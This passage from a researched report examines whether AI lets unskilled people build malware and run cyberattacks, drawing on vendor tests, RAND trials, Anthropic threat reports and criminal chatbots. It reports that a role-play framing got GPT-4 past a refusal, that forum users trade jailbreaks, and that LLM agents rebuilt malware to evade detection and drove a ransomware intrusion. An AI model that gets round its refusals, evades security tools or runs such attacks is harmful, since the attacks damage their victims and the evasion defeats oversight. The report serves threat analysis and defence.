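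Cato's term also appeared in the headline of a SecurityWeek column, *AI Giving Rise of the ‘Zero-Knowledge’ Threat Actor*, but Cato's Etay Maor wrote the column, so this was not independent adoption. Maor predicted that novices would soon go beyond writing malware to finding weaknesses and running multi-stage attacks. His only evidence was Cato's own experiment, though later tests have made the prediction more plausible.

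### Getting code that works

In 2024, specialists had good reasons to doubt that people without the skills could make working malware. Mercer and Watson (2024), in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, saw no noticeable rise in new malware since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They thought an LLM could teach and assist someone writing malware, but that a person usually had to correct the code. The quality of the code also depended on how much that person knew.

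Candid Wueest, a security specialist at the company xorlab, reported better results at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. He asked five models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4, for an infostealer whose code differs in every copy. According to SC Media's *BSides LV*, about 80 percent of the programs worked properly. But Wueest said that generative AI "needs a lot of hand-holding to code malware". He said the user has to know something about malware to guide the model, and how to turn code into a program that runs.

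The security company Netskope tested a narrower skill in *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025). It asked GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to write scripts that could correctly detect, without crashing, whether they were running on a virtual machine. Malware often checks for these simulated computers, which researchers use to study it.

| Where the script ran | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
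| VMware virtual machine | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Amazon cloud desktop | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Ordinary computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

A script that always returned "no" would have passed every time on the ordinary computer, so the high scores there mean little. Netskope concluded that the code was too unreliable for real use. But in a preliminary test, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 times on the Amazon desktop, where GPT-4 had nearly always failed.

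GPT-5 was also harder to misuse. When Netskope asked for a script that would hide in a Windows process and shut down antivirus software, GPT-4 refused until the researchers gave it the role of a security-testing tool. GPT-5 wrote a "safer" script that did not do what they had asked.

By late 2025, the quality of the code was no longer the main obstacle. But Wueest and the Netskope researchers were professionals who could recognise a broken program, so their results don't show what a beginner could get out of the models.

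### What beginners managed in trials

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people hacking challenges that formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not.

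AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial could still have missed a moderate effect of AI, because dividing 157 people by access to AI and again by skill leaves small groups. Novices gained most on the opening questions of a chain, so Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI ran into at least one, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times.

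The trial tested chatbots, and its results soon went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that can run commands as well as write code. With models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The trial's human participants, who had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, almost never solved the harder challenges.

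In Cato's experiment, Simonovich had to run each version of the program, judge it and report back. Claude Code does much of that itself, which removes a good part of the "hand-holding" Wueest described. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that unskilled people could probably exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they couldn't already.

However, RAND's researchers operated Claude Code themselves, and a beginner may find it daunting to install. The target systems also had nobody trying to detect and stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who may also be using AI.

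Beginners do not always gain the most. Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the agents made experienced teams much more productive but did less for weaker ones. Teams seem to have chosen whether to use AI, given the uneven group sizes, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The two findings are compatible, because the user's skill hardly matters when an agent can finish a task alone, but on a harder task someone has to notice that the agent has gone wrong.

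The range of security tasks that AI models can complete without a skilled person is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security task leading models could complete alone with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

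### From a program to an attack

Simonovich's program was a payload, the part of malware that does the harm. A thief also has to complete steps that Cato is not known to have tested, such as delivering the malware and avoiding detection, and then use the stolen passwords or find a buyer for them.

Criminals usually divide this work. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) describes it as a business with separate suppliers for the phishing messages, the malware and the "customer" support. The operation is only as reliable as its weakest supplier. Garg and Dev expected LLMs to let criminals do more of these jobs themselves, which would help a newcomer who knows no suppliers.

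Criminals have mostly used AI to help develop malware, as Simonovich did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 560 accounts (67 percent) had sought help developing malware. Only 54 had used AI to move between computers inside a victim's network.

They also gave each user a risk score that combined the person's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of users with medium or higher scores rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques also differed little by skill level. The least skilled users used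 about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro.

This suggests that low skill no longer prevents serious misuse. But the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic also chose accounts it knew enough about to analyse, so the people behind them may not be typical of criminals who use AI.

### How skilled were the real attackers?

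The person who best fits Cato's description is a UK seller described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The seller had been offering ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, before Cato published, for between $400 and $1,200. The seller used Claude to develop the ransomware and seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without help, but Anthropic judged the product capable.

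Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from what the seller asked Claude, which is indirect but reasonable evidence. The seller did know what criminals wanted to buy and how to advertise to them. The case study describes products and sales offers but no attack on a victim, which buyers would have had to carry out themselves. It therefore supports Cato's claim that unskilled people can write malware more than its claim that they can attack companies.

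Other people in the same report knew much more. A Russian-speaking developer understood the inner workings of Windows well but relied on Claude to write the code. Another criminal used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude made many of the decisions, but the criminal had given it detailed instructions on preferred methods of attack. Many of the prompts in OpenAI's October 2025 case also required deep knowledge of Windows.

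By early 2026, people of modest skill were using AI to attack on a large scale. Amazon's researchers attributed a campaign against more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries to a "low-to-medium-skilled actor" who used several commercial AI services, according to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*. AI helped the attackers find and exploit many firewalls with weak security settings, so they didn't need advanced flaws.

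In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer as the first ransomware operation that an LLM had driven from start to finish. The LLM agent broke into a server, collected credentials, moved to a second system and encrypted a database there (Paganini, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). At one point it rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run the same kind of operation (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*).

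Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, thought the attacker was probably unskilled. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he points out that a person still directed the LLM and that nobody had kept the keys needed to unlock the data. The victim therefore could not recover the data by paying, as *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (The Next Web, 2026) also notes. Walton told Axios that the LLM may also have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. If he is right, a person with little skill seriously damaged a company but mishandled the ransom.

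In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* made a stronger claim than Cato had, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* presented this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

The people in Anthropic's cases were not beginners, as far as their backgrounds are known. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were computer engineering undergraduates, and one had interned at a security company. A Russian-speaking operator whose tools included a browser password stealer appeared to work for a state espionage group. The skill of a lone French-speaking activist is harder to judge, because Claude helped develop the attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Anthropic says it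 chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical.

The cases show that one person can now do work that used to take a skilled team. This is a large change, but it differs from Cato's claim about people with no skill. The closest example to that claim is Anthropic's description of criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, who often told AI what they wanted and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

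### Why LAMEHUG is a poor example

Cato's experiment and LAMEHUG, the Russian state malware that VentureBeat linked to it, used AI differently. Simonovich used an LLM to write a program. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* explains that LAMEHUG instead used one during the attack, to generate commands that examined the victim's computer and stole data.

Someone had to build LAMEHUG, connect it to an LLM and get it to its targets before the LLM could contribute anything. Wueest called LAMEHUG "very basic", but he considered malware that connects to an LLM harder to make than malware that an LLM only helps to write.

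### What does AI add to what criminals could already get?

Criminals could already get an infostealer without an LLM. Garg and Dev describe markets where criminals sell one another ready-made tools and compete on reliability. Mercer and Watson report that some specialists think generative AI merely assembles malicious code already on the internet. Wueest's results fit this view. His programs worked, but they were ordinary infostealers. The models mostly repeated published methods when he asked how to evade well-known security products.

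By this argument, Simonovich spent six hours getting something a criminal could have bought. A commercial infostealer might also have been able to hide itself and send the passwords back.

An LLM can change malware as well as supply it. When Chrome strengthens its protection, someone who bought an infostealer has to wait for the seller to update it, while someone with an LLM can ask for a new version. The UK ransomware seller depended on Claude for this kind of troubleshooting. The Russian espionage operator in Anthropic's 2026 report went further and set up agents that kept rebuilding malware until security products no longer detected it. Sperisen and colleagues similarly argue that unskilled attackers used to need code prepared by better programmers, but can now have Claude Code write and run it on demand.

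Neither RAND study compared novices using an LLM with novices using a bought infostealer, which makes these arguments harder to weigh. The studies show that AI agents can now do things that unaided beginners cannot, but how much AI adds to what beginners can already buy from criminals has not been measured.

### Chatbots for criminals

Instead of inventing a world like Velora, a criminal can use a chatbot without safeguards. The first well-known one, WormGPT, appeared in July 2023, but its developer soon shut it down because of the publicity. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a successor, WormGPT 4, which cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. WormGPT 4 immediately wrote a working script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note. A free rival, KawaiiGPT, took less than five minutes to set up and wrote simple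 programs for stealing emails and reaching other computers.

Unit 42 concluded that such services had removed some of the skill barriers to cybercrime, but it also called several of the programs rudimentary. The audiences were small. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, and KawaiiGPT reported just over 500 registered users. Neither figure shows how many of these people carried out attacks.

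Some of these services are mainstream models under another name. Cato Networks later found WormGPT variants that ran on Grok and Mixtral. Xanthorox, for which VentureBeat and The Economist reported different prices, belongs to the same market, where buyers have little way to check what they are paying for. Anthropic describes one group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

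Many criminals prefer mainstream chatbots. Walton told Axios that users of hacker forums regularly compare models, trade jailbreaks and discuss how to write prompts. In July 2026, they were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which anyone can download but which take considerable expertise and computing power to run. The safeguards on mainstream chatbots therefore still matter for beginners, even though open models are catching up in cyberattack ability.
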